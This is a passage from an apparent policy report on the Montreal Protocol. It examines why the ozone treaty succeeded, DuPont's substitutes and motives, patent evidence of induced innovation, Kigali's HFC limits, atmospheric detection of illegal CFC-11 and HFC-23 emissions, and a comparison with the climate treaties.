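Before the decision, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The settlement covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. KT Press (2026), a Rwandan news outlet, reports that governments had not agreed on these estimates. The group also recommended a total close to the previous $965 million. The large carry-over may mean countries have been slow to use earlier funding, in which case money is not the only obstacle. But the fund depends on new pledges every three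 years, so donors can free ride on one another.

### Experts, American leadership and learning by doing

The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gave most of the credit to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, many of them in the EPA, NASA and the United Nations, warned governments of the problem and proposed the remedy. The history partly supports this. In the late 1970s, British and American scientists disagreed about how urgent the problem was, and so did their governments. By 1987 the scientists agreed more closely, and Rowlands, who interviewed a British official, attributes much of the European Community's change of position to this.

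These experts did not have to agree on everything to be influential. Governments agreed to binding cuts six months before March 1988, the date Rowlands gives for the scientific consensus on ozone. This timing is a problem for his argument that a regime cannot form without scientific consensus. The argument works better for the complete phase-out agreed in 1990, or if the scientists only had to agree that CFCs posed a serious long-term risk.

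Benedick calls science indispensable, but also argues that American leadership was vital to a strong treaty. As the leading American negotiator, he had a stake in that view. There is some contemporary evidence for it in his June 1987 briefing, which reported that West German and Japanese officials said American lobbying had led them to rethink their positions. But the briefing was meant to dissuade his superiors from retreating. American leadership itself nearly collapsed that spring, and the lawsuit, the Clean Air Act and the economists' figures all helped to sustain it.

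A third explanation puts more weight on what happened after 1987. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson emphasised the technology panels, where industry engineers judged which uses of CFCs companies could give up and how soon. Their work led to further cuts, which gave companies reason to look for more alternatives. In *Fixing the Climate*, summarised by the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor make a broader argument. They say the original agreement rested on a "thin" consensus, with limited agreement about the risk and few details about how to reduce it. Companies and local regulators then had to experiment, while regular reviews spread what worked and the threat of penalties discouraged delay.

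This account fits what governments knew in 1987 better than the other two do, and it explains how a 50 per cent cut became a phase-out. It is less helpful in explaining why states accepted the first cuts, where the low cost of the early steps and pressure from Washington seem more important. Learning by doing also requires useful results, and the engineers might have had few to report if the substitutes had failed.

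The Montreal Protocol shows that states can accept binding cuts before scientists have confirmed global damage or explained its most alarming sign, the Antarctic ozone hole. This disproves the claim that such evidence is always necessary. The order of events also rules out some causes, since results announced on 30 September cannot have persuaded delegates who voted on 16 September. But one case cannot show which of several conditions made the difference when all were present. Many of the same governments had failed to agree on cuts to the same chemicals in Vienna, but too much changed before Montreal for that comparison to isolate one cause. Scientists discovered the hole and published a much larger assessment, American producers accepted limits, a court put the EPA under a deadline, and economists found that the cuts would pay for themselves many times over.

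## Company records and patents: where the substitutes came from

Company records and patents suggest that a common explanation for the ozone treaty's success, that the chemical industry already had replacements for CFCs, is about half right. In 1987 chemists knew which molecules might replace CFCs, and some users needed no new chemical at all. But for refrigeration and air conditioning, companies did most of the work of turning those molecules into products after governments had signed the treaty. The *New York Times* wrote in 2002 that the treaty had worked largely because substitutes were "readily available". If that were fully right, the treaty would be a poor model for any risk that still lacks a cheap remedy.

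### What DuPont had, and when

Chlorine is the part of a CFC that destroys ozone, so the obvious candidates were similar molecules with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine. Inventors had been patenting compounds in both families, HCFCs and HFCs, since the 1930s, and by the 1980s manufacturers were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale.

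DuPont, which made about half of American CFCs and a quarter of the world's, began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s. In 1980 it reported that several compounds looked safe enough and suited some uses, but not all. Around then it stopped the research. The forecasts of ozone loss were falling, the new American administration disliked regulation, and manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

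DuPont took up the question again in 1986. That September it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise the alternatives. With the right incentives, it estimated, it could introduce them in volume in roughly five years, the time needed for toxicity tests, new factories and redesigned equipment. DuPont therefore had candidate substitutes and an estimate of the work, but few finished products.

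In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard. Early in 1988, several senators asked it to keep that promise, and DuPont replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel, whose only industry member was a DuPont scientist, published its findings on 15 March. Nine days later DuPont called for a total phase-out, a reversal that the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* described as dramatic. Its main hope for replacing CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, which still had to pass health and environmental tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

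DuPont's research spending closely followed the prospect of regulation. The figures below come from Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of the company's strategy and Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

| Period | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | $3–4 million a year (Smith) or about $14 million a year (Falkner) |
| Early 1980s | Nothing (Smith) |
| Mid-1980s | $5 million (Smith) |
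| 1988 | Over $30 million (Falkner) |
| 1989 | Over $45 million (Falkner) |

The two estimates of DuPont's spending in the 1970s are far apart, perhaps because they count different kinds of work. Even by the higher estimate, DuPont spent more in 1988 and 1989 than in all of the late 1970s.

### What the patents show

European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this idea and the broader claim that substitutes came before the treaty. Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every English name of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

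Few of these dated from before 1987, and the number of patents then rose steeply. But patenting might have increased across the whole chemical industry, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. It came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene that have many uses but no connection with ozone. Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty, then calculated

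effect = (change for CFC substitutes) − (change for comparison chemicals)

Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison group's trend would predict, an increase of almost 400 per cent. Articles increased by more than 500 per cent.

More than a third of the patents mentioned several substitutes, and this method counted each of those patents once per substitute. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as one and compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants with a similar history. This gave 84 extra patents a year, about 135 per cent more, and about 177 per cent more articles. The smaller estimates are probably safer, but they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

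Monthly counts show that patenting of substitutes rose gradually after the treaty, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30. The gradual rise suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions. Several firms were working on the same molecules and the first to file would win, so they would have rushed to patent finished inventions once the treaty made them valuable. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43 per cent of the patents. But within weeks of the Montreal meeting, DuPont and its American rival Allied filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies, though not a complete solution.

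Public alarm about the ozone hole may also have caused the rise in patents. Dugoua identified six substitutes used only where consumers would not notice them, such as in industrial chillers, and patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

The study is less able to separate the treaty's effect from that of other regulation. The estimate includes the effects of the stricter 1990 and 1992 targets and of the national laws that implemented them. It may also include the effects of the Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's phase-out announcement, both of which came before the clear rise in 1989. If the talks had failed, the United States might have restricted CFCs on its own, which would also have given companies a reason to invent substitutes. The patents are therefore strong evidence that most development followed the prospect of binding limits, but weaker evidence that the limits had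 to come from a treaty. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, since a firm may patent minor variations to protect a promising market, although the result held when Dugoua gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

### Precondition or result

Economists call this pattern induced innovation. When something becomes more expensive, firms look for ways to use less of it or replace it, and a credible future ban on a chemical has the same effect even before the ban begins. Barrett's theory, in which countries agree on large cuts only when these are cheap, usually treats the cost of cutting as fixed. Dugoua uses induced innovation to revise the theory, since the cost may fall because companies have already made some cuts.

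Suppose that ten countries can each cut pollution in two steps, and that each step one country takes is worth 1 to each of the ten. The first step costs a country 2 and the second costs 12. If all ten take the first step, each gains 10 − 2 = 8. The second step would cost each country 12 for a benefit of 10, so negotiators leave it out. But while complying with the first treaty, companies learn enough to lower the cost of the second step to 4. If all ten now take it, each gains another 10 − 4 = 6. This is still a prisoners' dilemma, because a country acting alone would pay 4 to get 1. Innovation has made the deeper treaty worth having, but the members still need a way to enforce it, such as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

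Industry thought it could manage the 50 per cent cut in CFCs agreed in 1987, starting with recycling, more careful use and existing products. A full phase-out needed new refrigerants, and companies had already made progress on these when governments agreed to the phase-out in 1990. In 1988, observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later, DuPont planned to start production by the end of 1990.

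Demand from customers also helped. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who took part in many of these efforts, recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that car makers jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a before it had regulatory approval. The promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest earlier than the treaty required.

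The treaty seems to have required a believable prospect of substitutes. Negotiators had a list of plausible molecules, a five-year estimate from the largest producer and some easy early cuts. If chemists had known of no promising molecule, the same treaty might have produced only shortages and requests for exemptions.

### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont expected to profit from regulation. CFCs had become a poor business. After the American ban on most CFC spray cans, producers had too many factories, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. Smith puts DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs at 1.6 per cent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 per cent in the early 1980s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill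 and money to make them.

Customers would not pay the higher prices of substitutes while CFCs were legal, but most could afford them if they had no choice. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds only $9. A worldwide limit would therefore create a market that DuPont could not create alone. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that DuPont encouraged regulation that would raise its rivals' costs.

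Oye and Maxwell (1994) find in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation tends to last when the regulated companies gain from it and many others share the cost. When a few companies bear the cost and the benefits are widely spread, the companies have more reason to organise than the public does, and regulation is unstable. Compensating the companies can then give them a reason to accept it.

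Another explanation is that DuPont feared American rules that would not apply to its competitors. The spray-can ban had already cost American producers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for aerosols. The lawsuit against the EPA made further American limits likely. NRDC, the environmental group that brought the suit, recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that the Reagan administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage without a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits over skin cancer, but neither its 1986 statement nor Maxwell and Briscoe's history mentions this.

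DuPont said that it followed the science. Its scientists ran atmospheric models in 1986 and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Its 1988 decision also came within days of the report presenting the new evidence. But DuPont did not have to go so far in response, and many CFC users who saw the same report continued to defend the 50 per cent cut.

These motives imply different behaviour. A company that saw regulation mainly as a way to make money would probably have invested early and pressed for a rapid phase-out. DuPont did neither at first. It had abandoned its research on substitutes, asked in 1986 only for a limit, and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the EPA's ten. Smith reports that its spending on substitute research did not reach the company's normal share of sales until 1988. A company that mainly feared unilateral rules would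 probably have insisted that any limits apply to its rivals too, and DuPont's support for the treaty did depend on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

Like DuPont, the British producer ICI had the money and skill to develop substitutes, but the British government was not threatening to act alone, and ICI resisted limits for longer. This suggests that the prospect of profit was not enough by itself. The comparison is imperfect because ICI still had a large aerosol business to lose. DuPont's profit forecasts and legal advice from before September 1986 would be better evidence, especially if they showed what the company expected to happen without a treaty. On the available record, fear of American rules best explains when DuPont changed its position, and the expected market for substitutes helps explain why it could go further in 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe give weight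 to both explanations.

### A divided industry

Falkner thinks the disagreement among companies matters more than any single industry motive. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and again in 1988, and each time made it easier for governments to ask for more. Hoechst did something similar in Germany. CFCs brought in only 0.5 per cent of its revenue, and it was moving from cheap bulk chemicals into more profitable specialised ones. In April 1989 it promised to stop making CFCs by 1995, and the German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early deadline. The French producer Atochem, by contrast, had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

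Companies' investments also shaped what their governments wanted next. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI moved more directly to HFCs. The American and French governments then defended a long life for HCFCs, while most other European governments wanted to end their use sooner. This was nearly the reverse of the two sides' positions before the treaty.

Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with the solvent CFC-113 and at first insisted that they could not do without it. Chemical companies agreed that it would be especially hard to replace, and the American military required its suppliers to use it. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other companies changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to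 126,500 in 1992. The change also destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. A company may therefore support regulation in the hope of a profit and still misjudge the market.

Electronics firms could move quickly because the solvent was a small part of their costs, was not in the finished product, and came from suppliers they did not otherwise depend on. They were also used to changing their methods. Switching was even easier for aerosol makers. American firms had already replaced CFCs with hydrocarbons, such as butane, or with pumps and roll-ons. Most European firms first hoped to use HCFC-22 but switched to hydrocarbons once competitors began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays.

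Refrigeration was much slower to switch. Its use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Cooling equipment lasts for many years, and a new refrigerant may require different parts and lubricants. Refrigerator makers also worked closely with chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The larger German firms first campaigned against the design and then copied it, and by 1996 the design had 90 per cent of the German household market. In the United States, safety rules for flammable gases effectively kept it out.

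### Exemptions for the hardest uses

Asthma inhalers were harder still, because patients breathe the propellant into their lungs. A company that changes the propellant has to reformulate the drug and show that the new version is safe. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's data was for a combination of HFC-134a and salbutamol, a common asthma drug. The treaty allows "essential use" exemptions for uses that are necessary for health or safety and have no feasible alternative. These exemptions let American companies sell salbutamol inhalers containing CFCs until the end of 2008, 13 years after the general phase-out.

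Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill insects, weeds and fungi, was hard to replace for a different reason. No other single product does all of this, and the best alternative depends on the crop, soil and climate. Industrialised countries agreed to end most uses by 2005 but allowed "critical use" exemptions, and they never limited its use for keeping pests out of traded goods. The American government and growers argued that alternatives were less practical in particular regions. Californian strawberry growers still had an exemption in 2016.

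Exemptions let governments ban most uses of a chemical before there are alternatives for the last few. But they also weaken the incentive to find those alternatives, and give users something to lobby for. In 1993 American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing, and that the first models with HFC-134a were only about to appear. The American government then asked DuPont, which had planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, to continue for another year.

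### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they solved the ozone problem almost completely, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner reports that companies and officials in the late 1980s wanted replacements quickly and largely ignored warnings that HCFCs and HFCs might need regulation too. Even the treaty's fund sometimes helped expand HFC production. It compensated developing countries for closing CFC plants and let them decide how to spend the money. China put part of its share into a new HFC-134a plant, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation.

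Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs. In the rest, companies had changed to a different technology, contained the chemicals better or dropped the product. But the 15 per cent included air conditioning and refrigeration, where demand was growing fast. CFCs and HFCs are both greenhouse gases, and Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the phase-out was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. According to 2013 slides published by EESI, an American environmental policy institute, growth in HFCs could reverse this gain.

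The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the ozone treaty's limits on production and consumption. It weights each gas by its warming effect instead of its damage to ozone. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so replacing HFC-134a with the same amount of HFC-32 cuts the carbon dioxide equivalent by 53 per cent. Most industrialised countries must reduce their weighted total by 85 per cent from a baseline by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India and some other hot countries have slightly longer. Members may keep using some HFCs indefinitely, which the treaty does not allow for CFCs.

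Industry again supported limits on a product that it was ready to replace. Courthouse News reported that an American trade group for makers of cooling equipment joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA to phase down HFCs. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer family of refrigerants called HFOs. According to The Intercept (2018), it wanted the EPA to help it promote HFOs and hold off options that were better for the environment. Producers' support can thus make a treaty easier to agree while steering users towards the next product that needs control. By the time governments agreed to limit HFCs, companies had been selling HFC-134a as a CFC substitute for about 25 years.

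## Atmospheric measurements: whether the ozone treaty worked and who broke it

Members of the ozone treaty report how much of the controlled chemicals they produce, import and export. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had reported their figures for 2024. These reports cannot show whether the ozone layer is recovering, and they leave out anything a factory hides from its own government. Air samples can help with both problems because CFCs, including those from unreported production, stay in the atmosphere for decades.

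### The world avoided

To estimate what the treaty achieved, scientists run a computer model of the atmosphere twice, once with actual emissions and once with the emissions they would expect if nobody had controlled CFCs, a scenario they call the "world avoided". In the best-known version, from 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production would have grown by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the world would have lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065, 67 per cent. Polar ozone losses would have lasted all year, and by about 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin would have more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

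The chemistry in these models is fairly reliable, since the models reproduce the ozone loss that instruments have recorded. The assumed growth in production of 3 per cent a year is much less certain. It is only about half the rate of the early 1970s, but it would multiply annual production by ten between 1987 and 2065. At 1 per cent a year, production would roughly double.

Even without a treaty, governments would very likely have acted before two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. Some American limits were likely even in 1987. The "world avoided" scenario assumes no controls at all, but the treaty's effect should be measured against what countries would have done alone. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1987 and 10 tonnes in 2000. If its use had grown by 3 per cent a year, it would have used 147 tonnes in 2000, so the treaty seems to have prevented 137 tonnes. But if the country's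 own laws would have cut its use to 60 tonnes, the treaty prevented only 50.

In simulations of past years, assumed growth in emissions has less time to compound. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues estimated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These estimates still assume that no country would have restricted CFCs on its own. A better test would run the same models with the emissions expected under national laws alone. The treaty's effect would probably still be large, since most work on substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration followed the prospect of binding limits, and many developing countries had little reason to restrict CFCs without a treaty.

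### Separating recovery from the weather

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, measures severity by the mass of missing ozone, which peaked at 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, covering about 27 million square kilometres at its greatest extent in September, 90 per cent of the record set in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

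Most of the difference came from the polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica in winter. Icy clouds form more readily when the vortex is colder and steadier, and chlorine destroys ozone fastest where these clouds are present. The vortex was weaker than normal in August 2025 and unusually large in 2026. Wildfires and volcanic eruptions can also enlarge the hole, as the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell explains in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

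Chlorine levels change much more steadily. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had stayed at its 2000 level. That is 10 to 19 per cent of the hole's actual size, so falling chlorine has had a real effect, but still a smaller one than the swings caused by the weather.

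Researchers have used two main methods to find this effect in the measurements. Susan Solomon of MIT and colleagues (2016) looked at September, when chlorine begins to destroy ozone and the weather has less influence than in October. They found that the September hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000 and, using a model, they attributed more than half of this to falling chlorine. October measurements would have been misleading because that month's hole reached a record size in 2015, after the Calbuco volcano erupted in Chile.

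Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone*, used a stricter method from climate research. They simulated many versions of the atmosphere with falling chlorine to find the heights and months at which ozone should recover, then checked how often natural variation alone would produce a similar pattern. Satellite measurements since 2005 increasingly matched the predicted pattern, and by 2018 the match was strong enough for 95 per cent confidence. This is better evidence than a shrinking hole, because a run of mild winters could shrink the hole but would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. It shows that the fall in ozone-depleting gases is healing the ozone layer, although crediting the treaty with that fall still depends on what would have happened without it.

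If countries keep their current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the UN's 2022 assessment. In 2026 NOAA and NASA scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. The UN has released the executive summary of its next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

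One reason for delay is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their figures as an escape rate of about 3.6 per cent and a 163 per cent rise in use between 2000 and 2024. For every 100 tonnes of feedstock used in 2000, the negotiators would have expected half a tonne to escape. By 2024, use had risen to 263 tonnes, of which about 9.5 escaped.

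Reimann and colleagues estimate that these emissions, which factories can release without breaking any rule, could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. The UN's date of 2040 is much earlier, probably because it uses a different measure of recovery, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators kept leaking the gas, but the leaks should have slowly declined with no new supply.

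Scientists can calculate how much CFC-11 escapes worldwide without visiting a single factory:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that sunlight destroys

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of an ozone-depleting gas and sunlight destroys 1/52 of it each year, or about 106,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 56,000 tonnes must have been emitted. An error in the assumed rate of destruction would shift the estimate for every year by a similar amount, so scientists know the trend in emissions better than their absolute level.

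In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. The extra gas each year equalled about one part in 400 of the CFC-11 already in the air, so detecting it took a long and very precise record.

The slowdown might have had an innocent explanation. Changing winds can alter how much CFC-11 reaches the instruments, and demolishing old buildings can release the gas from their insulation. Montzka and colleagues thought winds might explain part of the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other pollutants from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody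 was probably making the gas again.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. These admissions did not establish the total amount of CFC-11 involved.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there record a steady background level of CFC-11, with spikes when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather records to calculate where the air in each spike had been over the preceding days, then worked out which map of emissions would best reproduce all the spikes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from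 around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, since the two stations receive little air from most of the world.

China's government inspected foam makers and closed some illegal production sites, though the stocks it reported finding were tiny compared with the emissions. The treaty's members asked for more information and commissioned studies from their expert panels, but never formally found China in breach. The emissions still fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to the average for 2008–2012 (Montzka and colleagues, 2021). Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017.

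The timing suggests that exposure helped to end the violation. Park and colleagues also measured carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they often make alongside it. Emissions of both had been higher than expected after 2013, which supports the conclusion that factories were making new CFC-11. However, emissions of both fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some production may have stopped before the first paper appeared.

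The case is also weak evidence about penalties, because members did not restrict trade with China, although the possibility may have mattered. In November 2025 they did penalize a much smaller trader, North Korea, by suspending its right to trade in HCFCs with other members. This was the first such suspension, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The damage has continued since 2019 because much of the illegal gas is still inside insulation and will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes were added to this store. The range is wide because air samples can't detect gas that has not yet escaped.

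### The missing HFC-23

There is now a similar discrepancy over HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories can capture and burn the gas, and since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy it as far as possible.

NRDC dates the discrepancy to about 2014, when reported HFC-23 emissions dropped sharply but measured emissions did not. The gap peaked in 2019 at 15,000 tonnes, which warms the climate as much as 222 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts total emissions at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and 14,000 in 2023, still five times what governments had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China, which makes more HCFC-22 than anywhere else, were also well above the reported figures.

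The treaty's scientific and technology panels estimated the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes in 2025 and found no new industry or source that could explain it. The technology panel noted that a market in credits, which had paid factories in developing countries to burn HFC-23, ended in 2015. Factories that lost this income would have had less reason to run their incinerators. The panel called any link speculative, and the gap had begun to open before 2015.

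At the treaty members' meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to singling out a region, and the delegates removed the mention of eastern China, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Their final decision invited countries that make HCFC-22 to explain voluntarily how they estimate their emissions. The issue was still unresolved at the meeting in Kigali a year later. KT Press reports renewed concern there about the discrepancy, and campaigners called for better monitoring of HFC-23, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

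### Why one case was clearer than the other

CFC-11 and HFC-23 last long enough to spread around the world, so stations on remote coasts can measure the global total. Both have a distinct chemical signature and no significant natural source, so scientists can't mistake them for other gases or natural emissions. The stations in South Korea and Japan could measure gas from China without China's permission, which inspectors would have needed to enter its factories.

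A near-total ban is easier to verify with atmospheric measurements than a limit on emissions from a legal industry. After 2010 almost nobody was allowed to make CFC-11, and scientists could estimate how much old equipment should leak, so a clear rise above that amount suggested illegal production. HFC-23, by contrast, comes from plants that may legally make HCFC-22, in unlimited amounts if it is for feedstock. A high reading could mean that an operator switched off an incinerator, that the equipment worked badly, or that officials used the wrong formula. The rule to destroy the gas "as far as possible" also leaves room to argue about which of these is a breach.

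The uneven placement of monitoring stations is another weakness. Remote stations can detect a global rise in emissions, but locating the source requires stations downwind of it. The network covers Europe, North America and parts of eastern Asia much better than South America, Africa or southern Asia. If the illegal CFC-11 had come from one of the poorly covered regions, scientists would still have seen the global rise but might not have found the source.

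By 2025 the members' advisers had identified ten locations for possible new stations to fill these gaps, and the members set aside $100,000 to continue evaluating sites in 2026. Brazil is among the priority countries, according to Refindustry (2026), a trade publication. New stations would need their host countries' agreement, and a country that is hiding emissions has little reason to agree. A station in a willing neighbouring country downwind may be enough to detect those emissions.

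Meanwhile, the separate network that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that WMO warned in September 2026 that the world is losing its ability to follow the long-term recovery. The Antarctic hole may take another half-century to close, and scientists needed about 15 years of satellite data to distinguish the first stage of its recovery from the effects of weather.

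## Climate treaties: a similar risk with costlier substitutes

Climate change is the closest comparison with ozone loss. Carbon dioxide, like the CFCs, is an invisible gas that stays in the atmosphere for a long time, and scientists warned of both dangers before anyone could measure the harm. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reported that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent. But greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost the same as the year before, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Scientists now agree far more closely about climate change than they did about the ozone hole in 1987, so a lack of scientific agreement cannot explain why the results differ.

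### Three climate treaties

More than 180 countries signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. It committed them to the general aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, required them to report their emissions, and set up yearly conferences. It set no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the American government resisted them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for industrialised countries, which together had to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The United States accepted a cut of 7 per cent and the European Union 8 per cent, while Iceland could emit 10 per cent more. Countries could also trade permits, so one that emitted 104 tonnes against a limit of 100 could buy four tonnes' worth from a country that had stayed below its own limit. The Doha Amendment added a second round of limits for 2013–2020,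 but it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced negotiated limits with targets that each country sets for itself and is supposed to strengthen every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, and to 1.5°C if possible.

### What the United States expected to pay and gain

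Sunstein argues that American leaders saw the ozone treaty as a bargain and Kyoto as a bad deal. He compares estimates of what each would have cost and brought the United States, in billions of dollars:

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit if all parties complied | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acted alone | 1,352 | −325 |

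The ozone figures are EPA estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars and come from a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

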